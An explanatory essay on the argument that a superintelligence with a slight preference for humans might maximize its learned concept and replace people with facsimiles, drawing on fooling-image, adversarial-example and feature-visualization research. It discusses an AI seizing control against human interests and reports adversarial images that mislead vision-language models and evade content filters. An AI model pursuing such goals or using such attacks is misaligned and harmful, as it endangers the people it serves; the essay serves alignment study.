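# What maximizing learned concepts suggests about an AI's preference for humans

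## The argument from maximized concepts to what an AI would keep

AI alignment is the study of how to give AI systems goals that people would endorse. Much of its literature asks what would happen to humanity if a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly every task, took control of the world with goals nobody meant it to have. In the bleakest case, the system does not care about people at all. But companies train AI systems on human writing and reward them for helping users, so a system might also come to care about people a little, along with many other things. Some people find this reassuring because the universe is so large that a superintelligence could leave humanity well off even if it devoted only a billionth of it to us.

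Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that a slight human-directed preference (one about people, their survival or their flourishing) would lead a powerful AI to keep actual people. They think the AI would more likely satisfy the preference with a facsimile, a human-like object or being that takes the place of people.

Part of the case for this prediction is an analogy with neural networks, the trained programs behind modern AI. A network can learn to recognize faces or dogs in photographs very accurately. A learned concept is whatever the network uses to tell members of a category from everything else. When researchers search for the image that gets the strongest response from such a network, they often find one that no person would call a face or a dog. If an AI's preference for humans had the same structure, the thing the AI most wanted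 might be just as unlike a person.

### The claim

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares tried to explain why an AI wholly indifferent to humanity would destroy it, and said little about an AI that cared slightly. He did compare humans to horses. Cars made most horses economically useless, and the horses that remain are there because some humans enjoy having them around. Soares wrote that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them too, provided it enjoyed them more than any "puppets" it could build from the same matter.

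Soares made the most relevant statement in the comments, replying to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thought that even a tiny preference might be enough to keep people alive. Soares found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he did not count it as survival if the AI then built an optimized facsimile. He compared this to people who decide to preserve the natural environment. Given enough power, they might well end the suffering of wild animals or change the landscape to suit their taste, and what they preserved would then differ deeply from what they had found. An AI that changed humanity in the same way would produce a facsimile of humanity. Soares said that he had not thought much about these scenarios and was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

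Soares returned to the point in 2025, in a short reply to Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who thinks an AI caring slightly about people could save them. Soares wrote that if an AI had any weak preferences about humans, they would probably get distorted, and "existing ppl probably wouldn't be the optimum". Even if existing people were the optimum, he added, the result probably would not be good.

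Yudkowsky and Soares give a longer account in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish two meanings of "partly aligned". An AI might hold all human values at a low weight, in which case it would turn to human welfare once it had satisfied its other wishes. Or it might hold only some fragments of human values, in which case it might never do so. As an extreme example, they describe a superintelligence that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, and so repeats a single best day forever. They don't think this outcome is plausible, since engineers skilled enough to get that close could presumably get the last value right too.

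They then grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI comes to value "free people getting what they want", if only as a tiny item in an enormous list of wishes, and that it devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to this one. They still call the hope an illusion, for two reasons. One is that the AI's other preferences would interfere, so that an AI wishing to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them. The other is that the phrase leaves a great deal open. Among the readings they list:

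- the AI grants any wish within an energy budget, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity;
- it satisfies people's spite and vengeance as faithfully as their love;
- it holds people for ever to the values of the 2020s;
- it counts nearly all life forms as people, and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals;
- it stores people as digitized brains in an unattended simulation, where the first to master the environment become permanent dictators.

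Yudkowsky and Soares say these examples "aren't predictions." They expect that an AI would never start down this path, or that if it did, it would take a much weirder route. The examples support the claim that, of the very many ways to care about humanity a tiny bit, few lead to a future that people would want.

Another essay in the supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, deals with preferences that are not about people, such as an AI's love of symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but an AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if its notion of symmetry somehow required human beings, it could clone the most symmetrical living person, or engineer a better one, and store the copies wherever that took the fewest resources. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the poultry industry. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat kept chickens,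 but bred them to lay faster or grow breasts too heavy to walk with, and housed them at the lowest cost. The essay concludes that an AI has to care about people directly if it is to keep them alive and well. The claim about facsimiles extends this reasoning to an AI that does care about something like people.

### Hibbard's proposal and the molecular smiley faces

The dispute goes back to *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard argued that laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots would fail, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent lawyer would look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more complex machines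 as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard saw some of the danger in this. A machine that valued only a single number, such as average human happiness, might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so his model was a mother who values each of her children.

Yudkowsky first illustrated his objection with dolls, writing in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a recognizer of happy faces and voices. The design would appear to work until the AI had the physical means to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that this described a stimulus-response loop and not an intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, and that in this model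 human happiness would go together with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. Hibbard said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that his model of the world never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of values that tied them to something observable.

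In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which smiley faces replaced the mannequins. He asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's recognizer as its values would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that such a recognizer "will certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page from the same year, he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to rule the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. He pointed out that even the simple networks of the day could learn that distinction.

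Yudkowsky (2006), replying under the same subject line, denied that stupidity was involved. He argued that people call a result stupid when it is far from what they were aiming at. In his account, the recognizer is the machine's values, not code it can inspect and reject if it seems mistaken. A larger network would not help, because even a galaxy-sized one trained on the same examples could draw the same boundary. While the AI is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can mark one as a wrong answer. By the time it can make them, its makers' frowns count for almost nothing against the number of smiles it can produce. Hibbard wrote in a later message in the thread that Yudkowsky had shown no general problem, only particular examples that failed for trivial reasons.

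In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky then tried to show that the problem was general. He imagined training an AI on three smiles labeled positive and eight other items, including frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labeled negative. As the AI develops, it encounters new things: a fourth smile, more frowns and cats, galaxies, tiny factories and two molecular smiley faces. It could group only the fourth smile with the first three, or it could also include the molecular faces. Both groupings fit every training label, so which one the AI adopts depends on how it generalizes. Yudkowsky thinks people find the first grouping obvious because they implicitly consider what they want the category for.

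In the essay's second argument, the concept is correct and covers exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The AI would still behave well only until it had a better way to produce smiles than pleasing its programmers. After that, it would take a face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies. Hibbard had by then revised his design so that the machine would keep updating its idea of happiness according to whether the humans it recognized agreed. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the AI could then mass-produce whatever its concepts classed as a programmer saying yes.

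He returned to the exchange in the long version of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a conference paper on why no simple design would make a superintelligence safe. There he stated the point about stupidity more precisely, arguing that to call an outcome stupid is to say that it ranks low in one's own preferences.

Readers have since disagreed about what Yudkowsky's argument was meant to prove. In 2008 he had written that the real problem was "one of communication", of transmitting category boundaries that no set of training data could fully mark out. Some readers thought deep learning had made this argument outdated, because networks now seemed to learn concepts such as "face" fairly easily from examples. Others answered that a superintelligence would understand what people value perfectly well and would not care, so understanding had never been the difficulty. The texts support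 both readings, which are less opposed than they look. Hibbard planned to install the recognizer as a goal early on, so it mattered how good the recognizer was at that point. An AI that later came to understand its makers better would have no reason, judging by the goal it already had, to replace that goal with the one they had meant. Neither reading settles how a concept that sorts ordinary cases correctly behaves when something searches for its highest score.

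### How a network scores an input

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A picture enters the formula as a list of numbers, one or more for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, and the last layer produces a score for each category. In training, a program runs labelled pictures through the formula, compares the scores with the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have given the right category a higher score. After many rounds, the formula gives high "face" scores to faces and low ones to other things in the training pictures, and usually in new pictures of the same sort.

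However, the formula accepts any list of numbers of the right length, and training uses very few of them. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* counts the possibilities for a picture 256 pixels on a side, which has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel can only be black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into faces and non-faces. A few million labelled photographs leave open how to classify nearly all of these pictures. The network still gives each remaining picture a definite score, which depends on how the formula happens to extend beyond its training examples.

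The score of an input x is s(x). The input could be a picture, but it could also be a description of something an AI might build or preserve, with s(x) as the degree to which the AI's learned concept of a person applies to it. Networks can also learn a probability distribution p(x), which gives how likely x is to appear in ordinary data. Image generators and language models use distributions of this kind.

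### Four selection rules

What an AI would produce depends on both the score and how the AI uses it. Four rules for using a score cover most of the cases in the debate.

Sampling draws an input x with probability p(x) under the learned distribution, without using the score, so it mostly produces common inputs.

Tilted sampling draws from the same distribution after reweighting it towards high scores:

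q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s(x)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one works out the right-hand side for every candidate and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number β sets the pressure. When β is large, the exponential factor is nearly the same for every candidate and q is close to p; as β shrinks, the score comes to dominate. For any two candidates a and b, the odds are

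q(a)/q(b) = [p(a)/p(b)] · exp((s(a) − s(b))/β)

so a rare candidate can overtake a common one if its lead in score is large enough relative to β. The same q also solves an optimization problem. Of all possible distributions, it has the highest average score after one subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. One can therefore read β as the price of departing from what is ordinary.

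Maximization ignores the distribution p and searches for the input with the highest s(x), however unlike ordinary inputs it may be. Unlike tilted sampling, it can produce an input that has zero probability under p.

The last rule uses a threshold t and a cost c(x), and picks the lowest-cost x whose score is at least t. An AI that wanted as many such objects as possible from a fixed budget would act in much the same way, since a lower cost per object means more objects. This is the reasoning behind the quintillions of mannequins.

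A small example with invented numbers shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose an AI has a learned concept of a flourishing human community and must choose among a real community, a doll, and a noise pattern, meaning an arrangement of matter in which a human would recognize nothing.

| Candidate | Score s | Probability p | Cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real community | 8 | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| Doll | 6 | 0.01 | 1 |
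| Noise pattern | 20 | 0.000000001 | 50 |

Sampling yields the real community 99% of the time and the doll in nearly all other cases. Maximization yields the noise pattern because it has the highest score, 20. All three candidates pass a threshold of 5, and the doll takes the fewest resources to make.

The result of tilted sampling in this example depends on β, with a lower β meaning stronger pressure. At β = 1, the pressure is mild and the real community has a probability of about 99.8 per cent, slightly more than under plain sampling, because it is more frequent than the doll and also scores higher. At β = 0.5, the noise pattern has about 96 per cent and the community less than 4. The two are equally likely at a β of roughly 0.58.

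These outcomes depend on the numbers in the table. If the noise pattern scored 7, maximization would select the real community. If the threshold were 7 instead of 5, the doll would fail, and the noise pattern would be the lowest-cost input that passes. If the noise pattern also cost more than 1,000, that input would be the community. The noise pattern is a degenerate maximum, meaning a top-scoring input that people would not recognize as an instance of the concept. The example includes one by assumption.

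### The argument in numbered form

Soares and Yudkowsky make their case in essays, replies and analogies. The text below reconstructs the part that rests on learned concepts, in wording that is not theirs.

1. The AI has a human-directed preference, and this preference uses a learned concept: the AI ranks possible outcomes by the score that the concept gives them.
2. The AI searches widely, including among things unlike any it met in training, and brings about whatever scores best.
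3. The top of a learned concept is not a typical instance of the category. Some other input scores higher than the typical instances do.
4. Therefore the AI does not select people, who are typical instances, but something else that scores higher.

The second premise is that the AI maximizes. If it samples instead, the conclusion no longer follows, whatever the top of the concept looks like. With tilted sampling, the conclusion follows only when the pressure is high enough. If the AI looked for whatever satisfies the concept with the fewest resources, the argument would need a different third premise, that something requiring fewer resources than people passes the threshold. That something could be quite recognizable, as a doll is, so this version of the argument does not require a degenerate maximum. Yudkowsky's permanently smiling face and the stored human clones in the book's supplement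 are examples of this version.

The reconstruction also leaves out one of Soares's reasons. His comparison with the environment concerns people who know what a forest is but alter it because they want other things too. An AI's other preferences could likewise distort its preference about humans, even if that preference alone would have picked out people. Experiments on single networks cannot test this, because it depends on how several preferences combine. The experiments bear most directly on the third premise, which Soares defended with a claim about pictures when he answered Katja Grace's observation that neural networks produce convincing human faces.

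## Images that classifiers label with near certainty and people cannot recognize

Years before Soares and Grace disagreed about faces, researchers were searching for the images that score highest on trained classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Many just wanted to find out what a network had learned.

### Climbing the score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For a category c, they looked for the image I that maximizes

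S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here S_c(I) is the category's score in the last layer of the network, and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the image's pixel values and those of the average training image. λ sets the weight of this second term. Without the second term, the search could keep raising the score by making pixels more extreme.

The search changes the image and keeps the classifier's weights fixed, the reverse of training. A program works out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the score, shifts all the pixels a little in the better direction, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient ascent. Simonyan and his colleagues started from a blank image and got pictures that each combined several aspects of a category's appearance.

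They maximized the raw score, although classifiers usually report a confidence, which a formula called softmax computes from the scores of all the categories:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

A classifier's confidences add up to 1, so a search can raise P_c by lowering the scores of the other categories, without adding anything typical of c to the picture. When Simonyan and colleagues maximized P_c, the pictures were less clear than when they maximized the score of c.

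### Breeding images for confidence

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) searched for images that maximized the confidence of two networks. One was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and the other was LeNet, a smaller network trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. LeNet misread fewer than 1% of test digits, while AlexNet's top label was wrong about 43% of the time on a much harder task.

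The main search method imitated evolution. For each category, the program kept the image to which the network had given the highest confidence for that category so far. At each step, it picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran the result through the network. The new image replaced the stored one in any category where it received higher confidence.

Nguyen and his colleagues stored images in two ways. The direct encoding has separate numbers for every pixel, which start as random noise and change independently. The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One change to the formula alters the whole picture, and the functions inside it tend to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had already used CPPNs to breed pictures of recognizable objects,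 and Nguyen's team had hoped that their search would produce such pictures too.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The direct images look like television static. For 45 ImageNet categories, the search found static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence, but it failed for most categories. The CPPN images are bold patterns that often contain some feature of their category. The "starfish" has orange on blue, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many of the images repeat one element, and when the researchers erased some of the copies, the confidence often fell slightly.

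Gradient ascent produced a third kind of fooling image. These images were mostly unrecognizable, and the classifier again labeled them with 99.99% confidence. Adding a penalty on large pixel values, like Simonyan's, made them easier to recognize and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. DeepDream and feature visualization use stronger constraints of this sort.

Some of the images also fooled networks not used in the search. AlexNet gave the same label to about a fifth of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a network with a different design. Averaging the confidences of three networks made them harder to fool, but the search still reached 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

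People can often pick out the label a network gave one of these images when the only alternative is a random label. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed volunteers 48 of the CPPN images, each with the network's label and a random label from the same set. The volunteers picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, re-examined a version of the experiment that offered all 48 labels at once, and found agreement on only about 10% of the images, against 2% for guessing. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, do depict their category. For ten others, the researchers offered alternative labels for objects with the same superficial features. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that AlexNet had labeled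 a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement then fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. So a typical CPPN image has some features of its category, but too few for a person to tell what it is supposed to be.

### Adding fooling images to the training set

Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of LeNet to recognize fooling images, but could still breed new images that fooled them. They gave the network an eleventh category for fooling images, put 6,000 of them in it and trained a new network. They then bred new images against that network, added 1,000 of those to the category and trained again, going through fifteen networks this way. The median confidence for newly bred images fell to 73% and 76% in two rounds but recovered each time, and was 99.15% for the last network. The researchers estimated that fooling images made up about a quarter of the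 training images by then.

On ImageNet, by contrast, the median confidence that the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images in a category of their own. Nguyen and his colleagues suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained network had apparently learned to recognize the CPPN style, since it put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images in the fooling category even though people had bred them to look like real things. The experiment used only CPPN images for retraining, so it gives little evidence on whether static or images made by gradient ascent would still have fooled the new network.

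Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, had more success with digits. They trained networks to assign equal confidence to every class when given noise. The simple version used random noise images. The stronger version searched near each noise image for the image that the network classified with the highest confidence, and trained on that instead. On digits, noise optimized for high confidence had an average confidence of 100% with an ordinary network and 16% after the stronger training. The minimum possible is 10%, because there are ten digits. The networks classified real images about as well as before.

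The simple version was much less reliable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it cut confidence on random noise to 10%, but confidence on optimized noise was still 98.5%. The stronger version reduced the latter to about 11%, although the final test searched only as far from each noise image as the training had. Another test stretched the contrast of noise images and then clipped them to valid pixel values. A network trained this way on photographs of house numbers still gave over 95% confidence to half of these images, while the network trained on digits gave that much confidence to none.

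### Why the highest scores lie far from the data

Nguyen and his colleagues' main explanation was that a classifier learns only what separates its categories. If orange on blue is enough to tell starfish from the other 999 categories, training does little to make the network learn the animal's overall shape. Training also doesn't penalize high scores for images unlike any of the categories, because it includes no such images. Softmax makes this worse because it forces the confidences to add up to 1, and there is no "none of these" category. A classifier can therefore assign a category to a much larger region of possible images than the category's real members occupy.

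This explains why a strange image may score high, but not why it might score higher than a real one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason based on linearity. They were mainly explaining adversarial examples, in which a change too small for people to notice makes a network misjudge a picture. Suppose that a score is just a weighted sum of n pixel values:

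S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every value with a positive weight increases by a small amount ε, and every value with a negative weight decreases by the same amount, every change raises the score. With n values and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

A colour picture 224 pixels on a side contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Let each run from 0 to 1, and suppose, for illustration, that the average weight has a size of 0.01. A change of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, is invisible. Making it everywhere raises the score by

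(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

If the other categories' scores stay the same, this multiplies the odds in favour of the category by more than 360. If the signs were random, the increases and decreases would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.015. Ordinary camera noise therefore does little harm compared with what a deliberate change of the same size can do.

A weighted sum keeps rising as any value with a positive weight increases, so it is highest when every such value is at 1 and every value with a negative weight is at 0. With Simonyan's penalty, the maximum is at I = w/(2λ), which is a scaled picture of the weights. In both cases, the highest-scoring image need not resemble any member of the category. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. They plotted the signs of its weights and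 judged that a person would not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 according to this pattern raised the error rate to 99%.

Real networks are not weighted sums, but many consist of linear steps joined by a function called a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many regions and bends where two regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that networks bend more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This counts against the linear account of very small changes.

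Hein and colleagues proved that as almost any input is scaled up, moving it far from the training data, a ReLU network's confidence in some category approaches 100%. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. Scaling an input moves it along a straight line that eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, every category's score changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the fastest-growing score increases without limit. The proof requires values that can grow without limit, and pixel values have a maximum. But when Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images and clipped them to valid pixel values, ordinary networks still classified nearly all of them with more than 95% confidence.

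In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the score falls as an input moves away from stored reference points. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to classifiers trained on digits. A conventional network assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit for 98% of the images, and a radial basis function network did so for none. However, they could not get deep radial basis function networks to learn well, and shallow ones generalize poorly. The argument's third premise, that something other than a typical instance gets the top score, therefore fits the networks that engineers have found easy to train better than it fits learned concepts in general.

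Nguyen and his colleagues proposed another solution, a model that also learns the distribution p(x) and lowers its confidence when p(x) is low. Tilted sampling works in a similar way. But such a model has to estimate p(x) accurately for strange images. Goodfellow and his colleagues tested one that learned the distribution of digits along with their labels, and it misclassified 97.5% of altered digits.

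### Ties at the top of the scale

A real photograph can also score above 99%. When Nguyen and his colleagues ran 50,000 real ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, the median confidence was 60.3% overall and 86.7% for the photographs it classified correctly. The latter is roughly the same as the 88.11% for the CPPN images. Hein and colleagues found that an ordinary digit classifier's confidence averaged 99.1% on real digits and 100.0% on optimized noise.

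Confidences bunch together like this because softmax flattens near 1. If L is the logarithm of the odds in favour of a category, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). At L = 10, the confidence is 99.995%, and doubling L to 20 adds less than 0.005 percentage points. When L is above about 17, the result rounds to exactly 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic that computers often use for such calculations, so a photograph and a patch of static can receive the same confidence.

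If an AI's preference for humans had a ceiling of this kind, a strict maximizer would still choose the option with the higher score, however small the difference. An exact tie would have to be broken by something else, such as which option needs fewer resources or which one the search found first. A search that starts from noise will probably find an unrecognizable option first, because there are so many more of them. If the AI instead chose whatever needed the fewest resources among things scoring above 99%, a person and an unrecognizable thing could both qualify, and the choice between them would depend only on resources. We can't learn from image experiments how that would turn out for people, since a picture of static takes about as much storage as a picture of a person.

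A ceiling on scores also makes tilted sampling safer. In the worked example with the community and the doll, the noise pattern's 12-point lead made up for its rarity at a β of roughly 0.58. With Hein's digit confidences as the scores, noise would lead by only 0.009, and β would have to fall to about 0.0004 before that lead made up for the same rarity.

Real examples can score well below a model's maximum, which leaves room for an artificial image to outscore them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a picture fits a caption. A perfect match would score 1, but good matches reach only about 0.3. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for a single image that would score well on the titles of ten famous paintings. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles, while the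 image found by gradient ascent scored about 0.54 on all ten. Another unrecognizable image, optimized for 25 ImageNet categories, outscored 99.92% of the real test photographs in those categories.

Freiberger and his colleagues traced part of the weakness to a gap between the numbers CLIP computes for pictures and those it computes for captions. After they narrowed this gap, the old image outscored only 3.2% of the photographs, but a new search against the altered model found an image that outscored 63.2%.

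### Newer models

Optimization can still find images that score highly without showing the intended concept in some successors to AlexNet and LeNet. Fort and Whitaker (2025) found in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that adjusting pixels directly to raise CLIP's score for a caption still produces noise-like patterns, although searching at many resolutions together produces recognizable scenes. High-scoring failures don't always look like noise. *FuseDream* (2021) describes a search that started from a picture of a dog and raised CLIP's score for a cat, but the picture still showed a dog. *FoCLIP* (2025) presents fooling images that raise CLIP's score while keeping good visual quality. They can be detected by converting them to greyscale, which lowers their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals.

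Chatbots that accept images, known as vision-language models, remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available CLIP models to make subtle changes to pictures, and the changes also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In tests on disguising people's identities and evading content filters, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models. Because these attacks make small changes to ordinary pictures, they don't show what a model's highest-scoring image would look like.

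Some vision-language models now decline to answer when an image shows nothing recognizable. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine models questions about blanked-out images. The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave a definite answer in 72%. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), two of the seven models tested chose "unknown" for about 80% of noisy images, and the other five did so for 16% or fewer. These tests were much easier than Nguyen's because nobody had optimized the images to get a confident answer. Hein's CIFAR-10 network, which had only plain training, would have passed them too, since its confidence was low on random noise. It was almost certain about noise that a search had optimized.

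## DeepDream and feature visualization

Nguyen and his colleagues searched for images that raise a category's score in the last layer of a network. Each layer is made of units, and each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the picture and passes it to later layers. The same kind of search can adjust an image to raise the activation of one unit or a whole layer, anywhere in the network. With suitable constraints on the image, it produces pictures that people can recognize.

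### How DeepDream works

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, described a search of this kind that became famous as DeepDream. The user picks a layer and supplies a picture, often an ordinary photograph, without naming any category. The program then goes through these steps:

1. It runs the picture through the network up to the chosen layer.
2. It combines the layer's activations into a single number. Google's original code, in the notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, takes the square root of the sum of their squares.
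3. It increases that number by gradient ascent on the pixels, in many small steps.
4. It enlarges the picture and starts again, so that patterns from the smaller version gain finer detail.

TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a later tutorial from Google, uses the average activation instead. It processes the image at five sizes, each 1.3 times the last, with 50 steps at each. With only one size, the result is noisy and all the patterns have the same grain.

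Squaring the activations makes the process feed on itself. If the activations are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the effect of a pixel x on the sum of their squares is

2a₁·(∂a₁/∂x) + 2a₂·(∂a₂/∂x) + … + 2aₙ·(∂aₙ/∂x)

where ∂a₁/∂x is the rate at which a₁ changes with the pixel. If two units are equally sensitive to the pixel, one with an activation of 10 counts ten times as much as one with an activation of 1. A cloud that slightly activates the units for birds therefore becomes more birdlike, which activates those units more, until a detailed bird appears.

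Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole objects. Because the network was trained mostly on photographs of animals, it produced composite creatures in clouds, which the researchers named Pig-Snail, Camel-Bird and Dog-Fish. The results also depended on the starting picture, with towers and pagodas appearing on horizons and birds and insects among leaves.

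DeepDream can produce things that people half recognize and that never occurred in training. This is weak evidence for the argument's third premise, that something other than a typical instance gets the top score. The program strengthens whatever a layer already responds to in one picture, so it doesn't search for the input that scores highest on any single concept, and it stops after a few hundred steps.

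### Dumbbells with arms

Mordvintsev and his colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it towards a single category, such as "banana". They wrote that this works poorly unless neighbouring pixels have to be correlated, as they are in photographs. When they tried "dumbbell", the pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

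A learned concept can absorb things that merely accompany its instances, and training favours this kind of mistake because those things are useful evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flexed arm appears in 80% of dumbbell photographs and 1% of all others. An arm then multiplies the odds of "dumbbell" by 80, which adds about 4.4 to a score that works as the logarithm of the odds. Counting arms makes the network more accurate on ordinary photographs. But when a search creates an image to maximize the score, drawing an arm also adds 4.4, even though an arm is not part of a dumbbell.

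By analogy, an AI that learned about human flourishing from documents and conversations might absorb whatever tends to accompany flourishing there, such as smiles, rising incomes or users thanking a chatbot. If it then maximized the concept, it might prefer a world full of people who thank chatbots all day. The analogy is limited because the dumbbell network sorted photographs and had no preferences, so the experiment can't show which extras, if any, an AI's preference for people would contain. The optimized images also still contained dumbbells, with arms added to them.

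An accompaniment can produce a facsimile this way only if it raises the score without the thing it accompanies. This happens in CLIP, which scores how well pictures fit captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that many of CLIP's units respond both to a thing and to a picture of its name. CLIP's top label for one photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. After the researchers overlaid the word "pizza" eight times, CLIP labelled the photograph "pizza" with 83.7% confidence. Overlaying the word "trash" on photographs of other things made CLIP label them "waste container" 95.4% of the time, although the text changed less than 8% of the pixels. An optimizer looking for whatever takes the fewest resources to score above some threshold on CLIP's pizza concept would not need to make a pizza.

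### Constraints that turn noise into pictures

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, developed these searches into a method for studying what the parts of a network respond to. They mostly maximized channels. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. In general, the method looks for the image

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

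where f(x) is the activation, R(x) measures how far the image departs from what a natural image should be like, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Simonyan's penalty on extreme pixel values is a simple case.

Without a constraint, the search returns noise and fine, meaningless patterns that activate the channel strongly. Olah and his colleagues did not fully understand why, but they traced part of the problem to layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which makes some pixels affect the activation more than others in a checkerboard pattern. If the search runs long enough, some of what the channel responds to in real photographs also appears, but the noise dominates.

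Researchers have used natural-image priors, which are constraints that keep the image close to the statistics of real photographs. Two of the main kinds are frequency penalties and robustness to transformations. Frequency penalties remove fine noise by discouraging sharp differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step, but they also weaken real edges. For robustness to transformations, the program randomly shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.

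Learned priors come from a second model trained on real images. For example, a generator turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and the search varies that list instead of the pixels. Learned priors give the most lifelike results, but Olah and his colleagues warned that it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the prior.

A learned prior is closely related to tilted sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among photographs, and P(c|x) the probability that an image x belongs to category c. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an image among photographs of that category:

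p(x|c) ∝ p(x) · P(c|x)

This is the formula for tilted sampling with log P(c|x) as the score and β equal to 1, so static gets a low probability no matter how confident the classifier is.

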